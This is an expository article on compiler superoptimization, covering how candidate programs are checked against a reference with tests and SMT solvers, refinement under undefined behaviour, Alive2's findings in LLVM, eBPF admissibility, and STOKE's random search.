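# Superoptimization: accepting machine-discovered code by checking it against a reference program

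## How superoptimization separates finding code from accepting it

Superoptimization is the automatic search for the fastest or shortest program that does the same job as an existing one. The existing program, usually simpler than its replacement, is the *reference*. Each replacement the search proposes is a *candidate*. A candidate must first pass an *equivalence check*, which decides whether it matches the reference on every permitted input. The code is tiny, often fewer than a dozen machine instructions, but it may run billions of times in a loop.

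An instruction is one step of a processor, such as an addition or a copy, together with the places it reads from and writes to. Many of those places are registers, the few storage slots inside the processor, typically 32 or 64 bits wide. Programmers rarely write instructions by hand. A compiler produces them from source code in a language such as C, and a part of the compiler called the optimizer tries to make them faster.

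An ordinary optimizer runs a fixed sequence of passes, each applying predefined rewrites such as replacing a multiplication by two with a shift or deleting a copy whose result is never read. In *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization*, Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha (2026) say that such optimizers make millions of decisions in milliseconds, each backed by a quick local analysis that stops early. That suits a programmer who recompiles all day, but it misses optimizations. In one of their examples, a Swift program for the SHA-256 hash function, the compiler inserts a check that the array index t − 16 lies within the array. One analysis in LLVM, the compiler framework behind Swift, establishes that t − 16 is below 48, and another establishes that the array has 64 elements. No pass combines these facts, so a check that can never fail stays in the loop.

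The order of a compiler's passes can also make its output worse. A compiler may choose instructions before it assigns values to registers, although the best choice of each depends on the other. This is the phase-ordering problem, and Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, argue that in many cases only a method that considers such choices together can reach the best code. A superoptimizer does this by searching over whole programs. It can accept any candidate that behaves like the reference and is more efficient, even if no series of small improvements leads from one to the other.

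### A wrong candidate that passes its tests

One example task is to clear the lowest 1-bit of an 8-bit number, so that 00001100 (twelve) becomes 00001000 (eight). The reference program is a loop that starts at the rightmost bit and moves left until it finds a 1, then sets that bit to 0 and stops. If there is no 1, it leaves the number unchanged.

The candidate is x AND (x − 1), where AND compares two numbers bit by bit and keeps a 1 only where both have one. Subtracting one turns the lowest 1 into a 0 and the zeros to its right into 1s, but doesn't change the bits to its left. The AND then keeps only those unchanged bits. For zero, the subtraction wraps round to 255, and 0 AND 255 is 0, which is what the loop returns. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so a computer can run both programs on all of them. They agree on every value, which proves that they are equivalent for 8-bit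 numbers.

The program x AND 254 clears the rightmost bit and leaves the others unchanged, because 254 is 11111110 in binary. This gives the right answer for odd numbers, whose rightmost bit is their lowest 1, and for zero, so the program is correct on 129 of the 256 inputs. It is wrong on the other 127, the even numbers from 2 to 254, because it returns them unchanged.

A test case is one input together with the reference's output for it. Someone who tested only odd numbers could try all 128 of them and still accept this program. Ten random inputs would miss the fault only about once in a thousand tries, because it affects nearly half of all inputs. If a candidate fails on only one value of a 64-bit input, random testing will in practice never find the fault.

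### Asking for a disagreement

Testing code on every possible input quickly becomes infeasible as the inputs get larger. At a billion tests a second, covering every value of one 32-bit input takes about four seconds, while covering every value of one 64-bit input takes 585 years. Code that reads three 64-bit registers has 2^192 possible inputs, roughly 6 × 10^57, and would take about 2 × 10^41 years to test.

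The way out is to treat the programs as formulas. Each instruction is a fixed relation between the bits that go in and the bits that come out, and a loop with a known bound unrolls into a straight sequence of steps. An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) is a program that decides whether a formula over integers, bit strings and similar objects can be made true. The superoptimizer gives it this one:

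there is an x such that reference(x) ≠ candidate(x)

If the solver finds such an x, that value is a *counterexample*, and the candidate is wrong. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the programs agree on every input. *PrediPrune* (Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the smallest real examples. To justify replacing x × 2 with a left shift by one place, the solver looks for an x on which the two differ and finds none. Solvers don't have to try every input because they backtrack and learn from contradictions, and a single contradiction can rule out a huge block of values. They are not guaranteed to finish quickly, though, and they are notoriously slow on formulas with many multiplications.

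The bit-clearing problem is the running example in *Synthesis of Loop-free Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2011). The paper writes the requirement as a formula: for each position, if that bit is 1 and every bit to its right is 0, then the output has 0 there and copies the input everywhere else. When the input is zero, no position meets the condition, so the formula allows any output. Because a solver enforces only what the reference specifies, it would accept a program that returns a nonzero value for this input, even though the loop returns zero.

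A counterexample is also worth keeping. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, built a synthesizer around that idea, now known as counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Find a candidate that gives the right output on every test case collected so far.
2. Ask the solver for an input on which the candidate and the reference differ.
3. If there is none, accept the candidate.
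4. Otherwise add that input to the test cases and go back to step 1.

Gulwani and colleagues use the same scheme. Their small example uses two building blocks, "subtract one" and AND, once each, which can be wired together in six ways. Three of these compute x − 1, one returns x, and two compute x AND (x − 1). Suppose the only test case is 7, for which the reference gives 6. The search may propose x − 1, which passes. The solver then returns, say, 12, where the reference gives 8 and the candidate gives 11. Once 12 is added to the tests, only the two programs that compute x AND (x − 1) pass, and the next call to the solver finds no disagreement with the reference. Testing more odd numbers would not have ruled out x − 1, which is correct for all of them.

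In the worst case the loop has to collect every possible input before it stops, but in practice it needs far fewer. Solar-Lezama and colleagues had their tool fill in 512 unknown bits of a checksum routine with a 32-bit input. It finished after 25 rounds, although there are about four billion possible inputs. With 8,192 unknown bits it took 511 rounds. The completed code can look odd. For a routine that counts the 1-bits in a 16-bit word, the tool produced a version that shifts by 1, 2, 8 and then 4 places, which works as well as the textbook version's shifts of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

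### Why nobody has to trust the search

A check is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong candidate, though it may reject correct ones, for instance when the solver runs out of time. Any candidate that passes a sound check is correct regardless of how the searcher found it, whether by guessing, copying, mutating code at random or following a false theory of programming. A bad searcher wastes computing time and misses fast programs, but doesn't affect the correctness of the accepted code.

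Solar-Lezama and colleagues observed that a synthesizer can generate any candidate program if a verifier filters out the incorrect ones. Earlier synthesizers applied rules known to preserve meaning, so they could find only the programs those rules could produce. Later systems search in very different ways: STOKE changes machine code at random, Souper uses solver-based synthesis inside a compiler, and AlphaDev uses reinforcement learning to look for sorting code.

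Ishimwe and colleagues put a small neural network between Souper's search and its solver. The network predicts which candidates will fail and discards them, which together with an older filter cut compilation time by 51 percent. It sometimes discards a good candidate, leaving the program a little slower than it could have been, but the solver rejects any bad candidates it misses.

No later step catches faults in the check. If the solver has a bug, or the formula misdescribes an instruction, the check can accept incorrect code. A search that tries enormous numbers of candidates is likely to find code that passes only because of such a fault.

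### Massalin, Denali, and Bansal and Aiken

Not all early superoptimizers separated finding code from accepting it, and the first had an exact check that Massalin abandoned. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes this tool, which was written for the Motorola 68020 processor. It generated every sequence of instructions from a chosen table in order of length, starting with single instructions, and stopped at the first sequence that matched the reference, which was therefore also the shortest.

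Massalin's showpiece was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Sun's C compiler needed nine instructions for it, and a clever programmer could do it in six. The superoptimizer found four, with no jumps. They work through the carry flag, a single bit that records whether an addition or subtraction overflowed:

- Doubling x pushes its sign bit into the carry flag.
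- Subtracting a second register from itself, and then the carry, leaves −1 there if x was negative and 0 if not.
- Negating the doubled x sets the carry if that value was nonzero.
- Doubling the second register and adding the carry gives −1, 0 or 1.

The first version of the tool compared programs exactly, by turning each into a Boolean formula and matching the formulas term by term. It checked about 40 candidates a second, enough for programs of up to three instructions. Massalin then ran candidates on test inputs instead, at 50,000 a second, and could reach twelve instructions in several hours. For signum, the tests began with −1000, 0 and 456, then covered every integer from −1024 to 1024. Massalin originally planned to run the exact check on the candidates that passed, but hardly any of them failed it, and for most interesting programs the formulas did not fit in memory. Massalin dropped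 the exact check, read the remaining programs by hand, and reported having "yet to find an incorrect program".

That is decent evidence about one careful person and very short programs, but it is weak support for accepting programs this way in general. The signum tests cover 2,049 inputs out of about 4.3 billion. They omit −2^31, the most negative 32-bit number, which becomes zero when doubled. Massalin's explanation of the third instruction, that it sets the carry only if the doubled value was nonzero, fails for this input. The program is still right because a carry from the second instruction feeds into the third and sets the flag anyway. Someone relying on that explanation would have correctly accepted the program, but for an incomplete reason. The number of candidates also matters. If a test set wrongly passed one candidate in a million, a search testing 50,000 a second would accept a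 wrong program every twenty seconds on average.

Torbjörn Granlund wrote the GNU superoptimizer based on Massalin's principle, used it to tune the GCC compiler, and presented the work in 1992.

Denali, by contrast, finds and accepts code in a single step. Joshi, Nelson and Randall (2001) first described it in a Compaq research report, and a conference paper followed in 2002. Denali starts from the reference and applies equality-preserving rules to build a structure containing every program they can reach, then picks the most efficient. If the rules are right, every program in the structure equals the reference. Correctness therefore depends entirely on the people who write the rules, and their rules also limit what Denali can discover. Schkufza and colleagues doubt that an expert would know in advance which rules to write. The bit-clearing example shows why, since someone would have to supply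 rules that lead from a loop over bits to a subtraction.

In 2006, Bansal and Aiken's *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* returned to enumeration and restored the exact check. They wanted a table of replacements that a compiler could look up quickly, so they collected short instruction sequences from existing programs and searched for more efficient equivalents of all of them at once. The part of the x86 instruction set they used gave 5,453 single instructions, 29 million pairs and 162 billion triples. They cut the triples to 3.1 billion by skipping instructions that had a more efficient equivalent and sequences that differed only in register names.

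Each candidate first ran on two random machine states, and a hash of the results showed whether it might match any collected sequence. Probable matches ran on 18 more states (one all zeros, one all ones and 16 random). Only the survivors went to a SAT solver, which is simpler than an SMT solver and handles only true-or-false variables. Massalin had planned this arrangement. Contrary to Massalin's experience, Bansal and Aiken found a number of pairs that passed every test but failed the exact check. Almost all of these pairs involved computations that lose information. For instance, comparing two computed registers for equality gives false on practically every random state, so the tests never reach the case where it gives true. Random tests also almost never make two memory addresses coincide.

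Besides taking time to run, the exact check required someone to write formulas for the processor's instructions. This took about two weeks, and an error in one formula could have led the check to accept a wrong replacement. Small, computation-heavy loops ran 1.7 to 10 times faster than GCC's output, but whole applications sped up by only 1 to 5 percent.

One of their replacements computes ecx − eax − 1, where ecx and eax are two x86 registers, and leaves the result in eax. GCC used three instructions, which subtract eax from ecx, copy the result to eax, and subtract one. The replacement uses two, which flip every bit of eax and then add ecx to it. Both versions leave the same number in eax but different numbers in ecx, so the replacement is correct only where no later instruction reads ecx before another overwrites it.

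## What it means for new code to behave like the old code

As the replacement for ecx − eax − 1 shows, an equivalence check needs a list of *live outputs* in addition to the reference and the candidate. Live outputs are the registers and memory locations whose final values later code may read. The reference's *live inputs* are the registers and memory locations whose starting values it depends on.

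Schkufza and colleagues define two programs as equal if, whenever they start in machine states that agree on the live inputs, they finish with the same values in the live outputs. A candidate may therefore leave any value in a register that no later code reads. But it can't rely on another register holding zero, because the definition also covers starting states in which that register holds something else.

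The instruction mov edx, edx shows how much depends on the list. On a 64-bit x86 processor, rdx is a 64-bit register and edx is its lower half. The instruction copies the lower half onto itself, but it also clears the upper half, because the processor does this whenever an instruction writes to the lower 32 bits of a register. If rdx holds 5 in its upper half and 7 in its lower half, mov edx, edx changes the 5 to 0 and leaves the 7 unchanged.

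STOKE used this instruction in a routine from the OpenSSL cryptographic library that multiplies large numbers. The routine receives a 64-bit number in two pieces, the upper 32 bits in ecx and the lower 32 bits in edx. STOKE's code shifts the first piece 32 places to the left, runs mov edx, edx, and merges rdx into rcx with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. Without the mov, a 5 left in the upper half of rdx would flip two bits of the first piece, and the routine would multiply the wrong number.

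Suppose an optimizer deletes `mov edx, edx`. The deletion is correct if later code reads only `edx`, because the lower half is 7 either way. But it is wrong if later code reads all of `rdx`, as the XOR does, and the state with 5 in the upper half is a counterexample. The check can therefore accept wrong code if the list of live outputs omits something that later code reads. A tool that can't determine what later code reads can treat every register as live, since listing too many outputs only makes the check reject some good candidates.

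### Preconditions and guarded replacements

If an earlier instruction has already cleared the upper half of rdx, the optimizer can delete mov edx, edx even though all of rdx is live. The programs with and without it still differ on some states, but none of those states can occur at that point. This is equality under a precondition:

for all x, P(x) implies f(x) = g(x)

Here f is the reference, g is the candidate, and P is the condition on the input. The wrong candidate from the bit-clearing task, x AND 254, satisfies this formula when P requires x to be odd.

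Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, show how to turn such a partial result into a full replacement, provided that a program can test whether P holds:

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise

The guarded program h equals f on every input. Where P holds, h runs g, which gives the same result as f, and everywhere else h runs f itself. But h has to test P on every call. This isn't worthwhile for clearing a bit, since computing x AND (x − 1) takes less work than testing whether x is odd. It is worthwhile when f is slow, P is quick to test and most inputs satisfy P. For example, if f sorts a list and most lists arrive already sorted, P can be the condition that the list is sorted, which takes one pass to test, and g can return the list unchanged.

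If every caller guarantees P, the program can run g without the guard, and the same proof still applies. But without the guard, nothing protects the program if someone later adds a caller that breaks P.

An optimizer can often find preconditions in the surrounding code. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how Souper takes them from the branches a program has already passed. AlphaDev's best-known saving in a sorting routine is safe only because earlier instructions have put two values in order. A mistake in P can be serious, though. If no input satisfies P, the formula is true for any g, so the check accepts everything.

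### Undefined behaviour and refinement

Some reference programs have no fixed result on certain inputs. In C, adding two signed integers has *undefined behaviour* if the sum doesn't fit in the type, meaning the language sets no requirement on what the program does. Compilers also keep undefined behaviour in their intermediate representation, the internal language in which they optimize a program. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, found some form of it in every optimizing compiler they looked at, including GCC, LLVM, and Intel's and Microsoft's compilers.

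Compilers need *refinement* rather than equality for such code, because on those inputs there is no single result for the candidate to equal. A candidate refines the reference if, on every input, it can do only things the reference could also have done. It must therefore produce the reference's result when only one is possible, and may settle on any one of them when there are several. For code without undefined behaviour or other free choices, refinement is the same as equality.

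LLVM's two kinds of integer addition show the difference. Plain add wraps around, so 100 + 100 gives −56 in signed 8-bit arithmetic, which runs from −128 to 127. An add with the flag nsw ("no signed wrap") gives the same result when the sum fits, and otherwise gives *poison*, a marker for an erroneous value. Most instructions that take poison as input also return poison.

| x | y | add | add nsw |
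|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 127 | 127 |
| 100 | 28 | −128 | poison |
| 100 | 100 | −56 | poison |

A candidate must be at least as well defined as its reference. If the reference is add nsw and the candidate is plain add, the two agree in the first row. In the other two rows the reference gives poison, which any value may replace, so the candidate is acceptable. The reverse replacement is wrong because, for 100 + 100, plain add gives −56 and add nsw gives poison.

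The second replacement is forbidden because later passes may rely on the nsw flag, even though the two additions become the same machine instruction on most processors. For example, if the addition in the test x + 1 > x is nsw, a compiler may replace the whole test with "true", because the only 8-bit x for which it could fail is 127, and there the sum is poison. With plain addition, 127 + 1 is −128, so the test is false and the same simplification is wrong. If an optimizer adds the nsw flag without ruling out overflow, a later pass may therefore change the program's answer.

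Ordinary compilation is a chain of refinements. Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1*, which introduces a tool that checks refinement, follows the addition of two int values through a compiler. C defines the sum only within a range that may be as narrow as −32,767 to 32,767. In LLVM's intermediate representation, the range is typically that of a 32-bit number, and on an x86 or ARM processor, sums outside that range wrap around. Each translation defines sums that were previously undefined, and neither translation is legal in reverse.

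LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour ranks the possibilities from least to most defined, and an optimizer may replace something only with an item further down the list:

- Immediate undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero. It releases the compiler from every requirement on that run, including earlier ones. If a program prints a message and is then certain to reach undefined behaviour, the compiler may delete the printing too.
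- Poison.
- Undef, which stands for any value of its type, and possibly a different one each time an instruction reads it.
- A frozen value, which is arbitrary but the same at every use.
- An ordinary value.

An optimizer may not replace y × 2 with y + y if y could be undef. Each use of undef may take a different value, so the two uses in y + y may be 0 and 1, which gives 1, while y × 2 is always even. LLVM's developers have been trying to get rid of undef because of problems like this. *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) reports eliminating 58 percent of its uses in LLVM's code over five years. Most of what remains comes from reading memory that the program never initialized.

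### How Alive2 checks refinement

Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, present in full, takes an LLVM function before and after optimization and checks whether the second refines the first. It needs no changes to the compiler, and several language-model optimizers now use it as their judge. It represents each variable by two formulas, one for the value and one for whether the value is poison, and it allows the function's arguments to be poison or undef as well. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for a failure, in seven steps:

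1. Is one of the preconditions impossible to satisfy?
2. Can the candidate have immediate undefined behaviour where the reference has none?
3. Where the reference has none, can one function return and the other not?
4. Can the candidate return poison where the reference doesn't?
5. Can the candidate return undef where the reference returns neither undef nor poison?
6. Can the two return different values where the reference's value is well defined?
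7. Can the candidate leave memory in a state that doesn't refine the reference's?

The first step guards against the precondition that accepts everything. If the solver finds no failure in any step, Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!"

Alive2 checks a function with loops by copying each loop body a fixed number of times and ignoring every run that would need more copies. The check is therefore not sound for loops that can run past the limit. With four copies, it would accept a candidate that first goes wrong on the fifth pass. The number of copies needed depends on the optimization. For example, a compiler may pack 32 passes of a loop into one pass of a faster loop, and Alive2 then needs at least 64 copies of the original body to cover two passes of the new one. Code without loops, which is most of what superoptimizers work on, doesn't have this problem.

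Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 LLVM bugs that other people had reported, to see what it misses. It caught 29. Of the seven it missed, one needed about 65,000 iterations of a loop and one involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support. It missed the other five because it assumed that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, even when the called function has a pointer to them. After the researchers rewrote the seven tests by hand to avoid these limits, Alive2 found every bug but one, where the solver timed out after an hour.

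### What Alive2 found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests, which LLVM was already passing, and it reported 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that fail by design. The largest group, 43, consisted of optimizations that are wrong when a value is undef. They reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 by publication. The tests had missed these bugs because they mostly compare the optimized code with an expected pattern. For example, Lopes and Regehr explain that a test of whether LLVM turns division by a power of two into a shift may check only for a shift instruction.

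One of the bugs concerned the sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, in which every addition had the nsw flag. LLVM rearranged it to compute a + c and b + d in parallel and then add the results, but kept the flags. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the original order gives 0, then 100, then 0, and never overflows. The new order starts with 100 + 100, which overflows and gives poison. On a processor whose additions wrap around, both orders end at 0, so a test that ran the code would have passed. The fix was to drop the nsw flags from the new version.

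In another bug, LLVM deleted the addition of +0.0 to a floating-point product. Floating-point numbers include both +0.0 and −0.0, and adding +0.0 to −0.0 gives +0.0, so the deletion could change the sign of a zero. Many callers would never notice the change. Exact equality can be stricter than callers need because, as Ye and colleagues point out, some floating-point results only have to fall within a tolerance.

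Lopes and colleagues also tried Alive2 on five real programs, including the database SQLite. LLVM's optimizations made about 24,400 changes to functions, counting one for each step or batch of steps that altered a function. Alive2 validated 5,364 of these changes, or 22 percent, and found 84 violations. Just over half of the changes involved features that Alive2 didn't support, and most of the other undecided checks ran out of time. Someone looking for compiler bugs can set aside the undecided changes, but a superoptimizer has to reject them, so about three-quarters of these changes would have failed the check even though Alive2 found no fault in them.

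Most of the 84 violations came from LLVM replacing "if x then y, else false" with x AND y. The two are equal for ordinary true-or-false values. But if x is false and y is poison, the first gives false, because it never uses y, and the second gives poison.

A checker can enforce refinement only if people agree on what the reference means, and LLVM's developers often disagreed. The if-then-else instruction could treat poison in at least five ways, and different parts of LLVM followed different rules, so LLVM compiled some programs incorrectly. The researchers had to get the developers to settle on one rule before anyone could tell which optimizations were wrong, and their work led to eight patches to LLVM's language reference.

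The researchers also found six soundness bugs in the solver, Z3, while building Alive2. Z3 is part of Alive2's *trusted base*, everything that must be correct for an acceptance to be reliable.

LLVM still does not fully meet this standard. Lobo and colleagues report that Alive2 finds 136 wrong optimizations in LLVM's test suite, 25 of which would become correct if LLVM removed undef.

### Running time and admissibility

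All of these relations compare what two programs compute, but how a program computes it can also matter. Suppose a server checks a 16-byte secret by comparing it with the one a visitor sends. The reference compares all 16 bytes before returning yes or no, while a candidate stops at the first byte that differs. The candidate returns the same answer on every input, so it passes an equality check, and a superoptimizer selects it because it is faster. But an attacker who can measure the running time can find the first byte by trying its 256 possible values and seeing which one takes longer, then move on to the second. This takes at most 4,096 guesses, whereas guessing all 16 bytes at once could take 2^128.

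Cryptographers therefore want code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. Equality can't express this, because it compares two programs on the same input, while a timing leak shows up only when one program runs on two different secrets. STOKE's search treats speed as a separate cost, which Schkufza and colleagues estimate by adding up the average delay of each instruction. In the OpenSSL routine, GCC's version contains a jump that it takes or skips depending on a carry, so its path depends on the numbers it is multiplying. STOKE's version has no jumps, which is an improvement for cryptography, although neither the equality check nor the cost function required this.

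A program may also have to meet requirements its author did not set. Linux lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they filter network packets or monitor for suspicious activity. Before such a program runs, the kernel's verifier analyses it and rejects it unless it can show that the program terminates, stays within a size limit and uses memory safely. The analysis is conservative, so the verifier also rejects some safe programs.

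*EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a superoptimizer for eBPF and reports that the eBPF verifier rejected some candidates that were equivalent to their references. One candidate replaced two adjacent 8-bit stores with a single 16-bit store. Both versions leave the same bytes in memory, but the verifier requires a 16-bit store to start on a 16-bit boundary, and this one didn't. Another candidate wrote a constant directly to memory, whereas the reference first put it in register r2. The two are equivalent because nothing later reads that value from r2. But the verifier rejects the direct store if the address comes from a pointer to the program's context (the data the kernel passes to it), because it doesn't allow constants to be stored directly through such a pointer.

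EPSO therefore checks candidates for both safety and equivalence. The researchers built the safety check from the relevant rules in the verifier's main routine for checking instructions. EPSO tries candidates in order of cost. If one passes the test cases and then the safety check, EPSO uses a solver to check equivalence, with a formula that accounts for which registers are live and the range of values each can hold. It stores each accepted replacement as a general rule and repeats both checks whenever it applies the rule to a new program. EPSO found 795 rules this way and made programs 24 percent smaller on average than the Clang compiler's output. All of the optimized programs passed the kernel's verifier.

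A mistake in the safety check is less serious than one in the equivalence check. If EPSO's copy of the rules falls out of date, the kernel rejects the program and the developer finds out on loading it. But if EPSO accepts a candidate that isn't equivalent to the reference, the kernel may well load it, because the verifier never compares the two.

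## STOKE: random search over machine code, checked by a solver

Massalin tried every sequence of instructions, as did Bansal and Aiken, but this works only for very short code. Massalin also had to limit the search to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction, while a 64-bit x86 processor has nearly 400, some with more than 20 variants.

STOKE makes a random change to a candidate program, decides whether to keep the change, and repeats this millions of times. An SMT solver then checks the promising results. Because STOKE doesn't try every possible program, it can't guarantee that it finds the best one. It works directly on machine code, so the source language doesn't matter. The original version handles only code without loops.

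### Scoring a candidate

STOKE gives each candidate a cost and looks for the lowest:

cost(candidate) = eq(candidate) + perf(candidate)

The first term measures how far the candidate is from matching the reference, and is zero only if the two are equivalent. The second estimates running time by adding up the instructions' average delays. A candidate is an optimization if its first term is zero and its second is lower than the reference's.

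During the search, STOKE estimates the first term from test cases. It runs the original program and records the registers and memory when the program reaches the reference, collecting 32 such states by default. It then runs each candidate from the same states, counts the bits in the live outputs that differ from the reference's, and adds a penalty for errors such as reading an invalid address. Candidates run in a sandbox that catches these errors before they do damage.

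Counting wrong bits gives the search credit for partial progress. But a candidate can compute exactly the right value and still score badly because the value is in the wrong register. Schkufza and colleagues illustrate this with four small registers. Suppose the reference leaves 1111 in al, which is the only live output, and a candidate leaves these values:

| Register | Value | Wrong bits | Penalty for wrong register | Cost |
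|---|---|---|---|---|
| al | 0000 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| bl | 1000 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| cl | 1100 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dl | 1111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A strict comparison checks only al and gives a cost of 4, the worst possible. STOKE's relaxed version takes the lowest cost in the table, 1. The candidate needs only one more instruction, to copy dl to al. The cost still can't reach zero until the right value is in the right register, so the relaxed version doesn't accept incorrect code.

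This change made a large difference on the OpenSSL multiplication routine known as the Montgomery kernel. By the time the relaxed cost function led to a solution, the strict one had done only slightly better than purely random search. Schkufza and colleagues explain that the relaxed cost function lets one candidate develop several partial computations at once, in different registers.

### Random edits and the Metropolis rule

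A candidate has a fixed number of slots, each of which holds an instruction or is empty. At each step STOKE makes one of four edits:

- It changes the operation of a random instruction, for example from an addition to a subtraction.
- It changes one of an instruction's operands, for example from rdx to rcx.
- It swaps two instructions.
- It replaces a whole instruction with a random one or with an empty slot.

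The last kind of edit can also fill an empty slot, so it covers insertion and deletion. Enough of these edits can turn any program that fits in the slots into any other.

If STOKE kept only edits that lowered the cost, it would get stuck as soon as every single edit made the program worse. It therefore uses the Metropolis rule, which sometimes keeps a worse program. The rule aims to visit each program R with a probability that falls as its cost rises:

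p(R) = exp(−β × cost(R)) / Z

Here β is a constant that the user sets, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z, because that would require the cost of every possible program. But the rule needs only the ratio between the probabilities of the new program R* and the current one, and Z cancels:

p(R*) / p(R) = exp(−β × (cost(R*) − cost(R)))

If the new program's cost function value is no higher than the current one's, this ratio is at least one and STOKE keeps the edit. Otherwise, STOKE keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio. This simple form is valid because STOKE is equally likely to propose an edit and its reverse.

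The tutorial in the *STOKE* software repository sets β to 1. The search then keeps 37 percent of edits that raise the cost by 1 and 0.7 percent of those that raise it by 5. It keeps about two in a billion of those that raise it by 20. With a smaller β, it would keep more of these worse programs.

The rule also lets STOKE skip many of its tests. Before running the new program, STOKE draws the random number that will decide whether it accepts the edit, and computes the highest cost that number would allow. For example, if the current cost is 20, β is 1 and the random number is 0.05, the limit is about 23. STOKE adds up the cost test by test and stops as soon as the total passes 23. At its peak on the Montgomery kernel, it evaluated between 100,000 and 1 million candidates a second.

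### Starting from random code

An early version of STOKE always started from the reference, which in these experiments was LLVM's unoptimized output. It could turn this into code about as good as GCC produces at -O3, its highest standard optimization setting, but couldn't match code experts had written by hand.

Ordinary compiler optimizations are small steps between correct programs, such as deleting a useless instruction, and random edits can easily make the same steps. But the best code for the Montgomery kernel uses a different algorithm from the compiler's version. To reach it, the search would have to build the new code beside the old, with the cost function rising as it did so, and then delete the old code at the end. The Metropolis rule permits this, but the chance of it happening in a reasonable time is practically zero.

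Schkufza and colleagues split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random code and looks only for programs that match the reference, ignoring speed. The optimization phase starts from a program known to be correct and uses both parts of the cost function, correctness and speed. It may pass through incorrect programs on the way to a faster correct one. If synthesis finds nothing, the optimization phase starts from the reference itself.

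Surprisingly, a search that starts from random code can work. Schkufza and colleagues found that it succeeds when it can discover parts of a correct program one at a time. On the Montgomery kernel, the cost function's value fell as more of the final program's instructions appeared.

The cost function can favor useless programs, for example when the task is to round a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has exactly one 1-bit, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test, for a cost of 32 over 32 tests. A program that does half of the right computation may well get more bits wrong, so the search is unlikely to move away from the program that returns zero. The solver would reject that program, but the rejection doesn't show which change to try next.

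### Why tests guide and the solver decides

Checking every candidate with the solver would be possible in principle, but much slower than running tests. In 2013 Schkufza and colleagues could make fewer than 100 solver checks a second, compared with nearly 500,000 test runs, which is enough to test more than 15,000 candidates a second at 32 tests each. By 2016 their improved version of STOKE could do between 1 million and 10 million test runs a second, but still fewer than 1,000 solver checks.

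The solver's answer is also less useful for guiding a search because it shows only whether two programs are equal. A program with one wrong bit gets the same answer as one with sixty-four wrong bits.

STOKE therefore calls the solver only when a candidate passes every test. If the solver finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests, as in the counterexample-guided loop. In practice, the tests predicted the solver's answer well after only a few counterexamples.

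For the final check, STOKE translates both programs into formulas over bits for the solver Z3. Registers become strings of 8 to 256 bits. The formulas require both programs to start with the same live inputs, and each instruction adds a condition on how it changes the registers and memory. Memory accesses become pairs of an address and a one-byte value, and equal addresses must have equal values. STOKE then uses Z3 to check whether any starting state makes the live outputs differ.

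Schkufza and colleagues call this procedure sound, but it relies on some conditions. Their definition of equality doesn't cover programs that crash, though they note it could be extended. They also made two simplifications so that Z3 would finish in a reasonable time.

The first concerns the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its local variables. STOKE assumes that the code always refers to the stack by a fixed distance from the register rsp, so it can treat each location as a separate named variable. This suits the unoptimized code that LLVM produces. But if a program also reached one of these locations through a pointer in another register, the formula could treat the same memory as two separate locations, and the check might accept a wrong candidate. The assumption is therefore part of the trusted base.

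The second simplification treats 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown functions. Z3 can use the fact that multiplying the same two numbers twice gives the same result, but it can't compute that result. Without this simplification, Z3 failed to finish when a problem had two or more such operations, and the benchmarks had up to four.

Treating multiplication as an unknown function can make the check reject a correct candidate. Suppose the reference computes x × 3 and the candidate computes x + x + x. Z3 may interpret multiplication as a function for which 5 × 3 is 7, and report that the programs differ when x is 5 because the candidate gives 15. On a real processor both give 15. The simplification can't make the check accept an incorrect candidate, because programs that agree for every function that could stand in for multiplication also agree for real multiplication.

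### How the solver could accept the Montgomery kernel

The Montgomery kernel is hard to verify this way because it replaces four multiplications with one. The kernel multiplies two 64-bit numbers and adds two more to the product. The result is at most 2^128 − 1, so it always fits in two registers.

GCC's version splits the multiplication into parts. If a and b are the two numbers, and each has an upper half and a lower half, then:

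a × b = (a1 × b1) × 2^64 + (a1 × b0 + a0 × b1) × 2^32 + (a0 × b0)

Here a1 and b1 are the upper halves, and a0 and b0 are the lower halves. GCC's code computes each of the four products on the right-hand side separately. STOKE found a version that uses the processor's instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and keeps all 128 bits of the result.

The two sides are equal by school algebra, but a solver that treats multiplication as an unknown function can't prove it, because it has no rule relating the four small products to the large one. Schkufza and colleagues say they gave Z3 "a small set of special-purpose axioms" about multiplication and division. An axiom stating the equation above would supply that rule.

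Their published account describes STOKE's output as provably correct, but doesn't list these axioms or show Z3's proof for this kernel, STOKE's best-known result. The axioms matter because they are also part of the trusted base. They let the solver accept more correct programs, but if one is false, the solver could accept a wrong program.

### STOKE's results

Schkufza and colleagues tested STOKE on 28 benchmarks. Twenty-five were bit-manipulation tasks that Gulwani and colleagues had also used, taken from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of tricks for such problems. The other three were the Montgomery kernel, a linear algebra routine called SAXPY, and a loop that doubles every number in a linked list.

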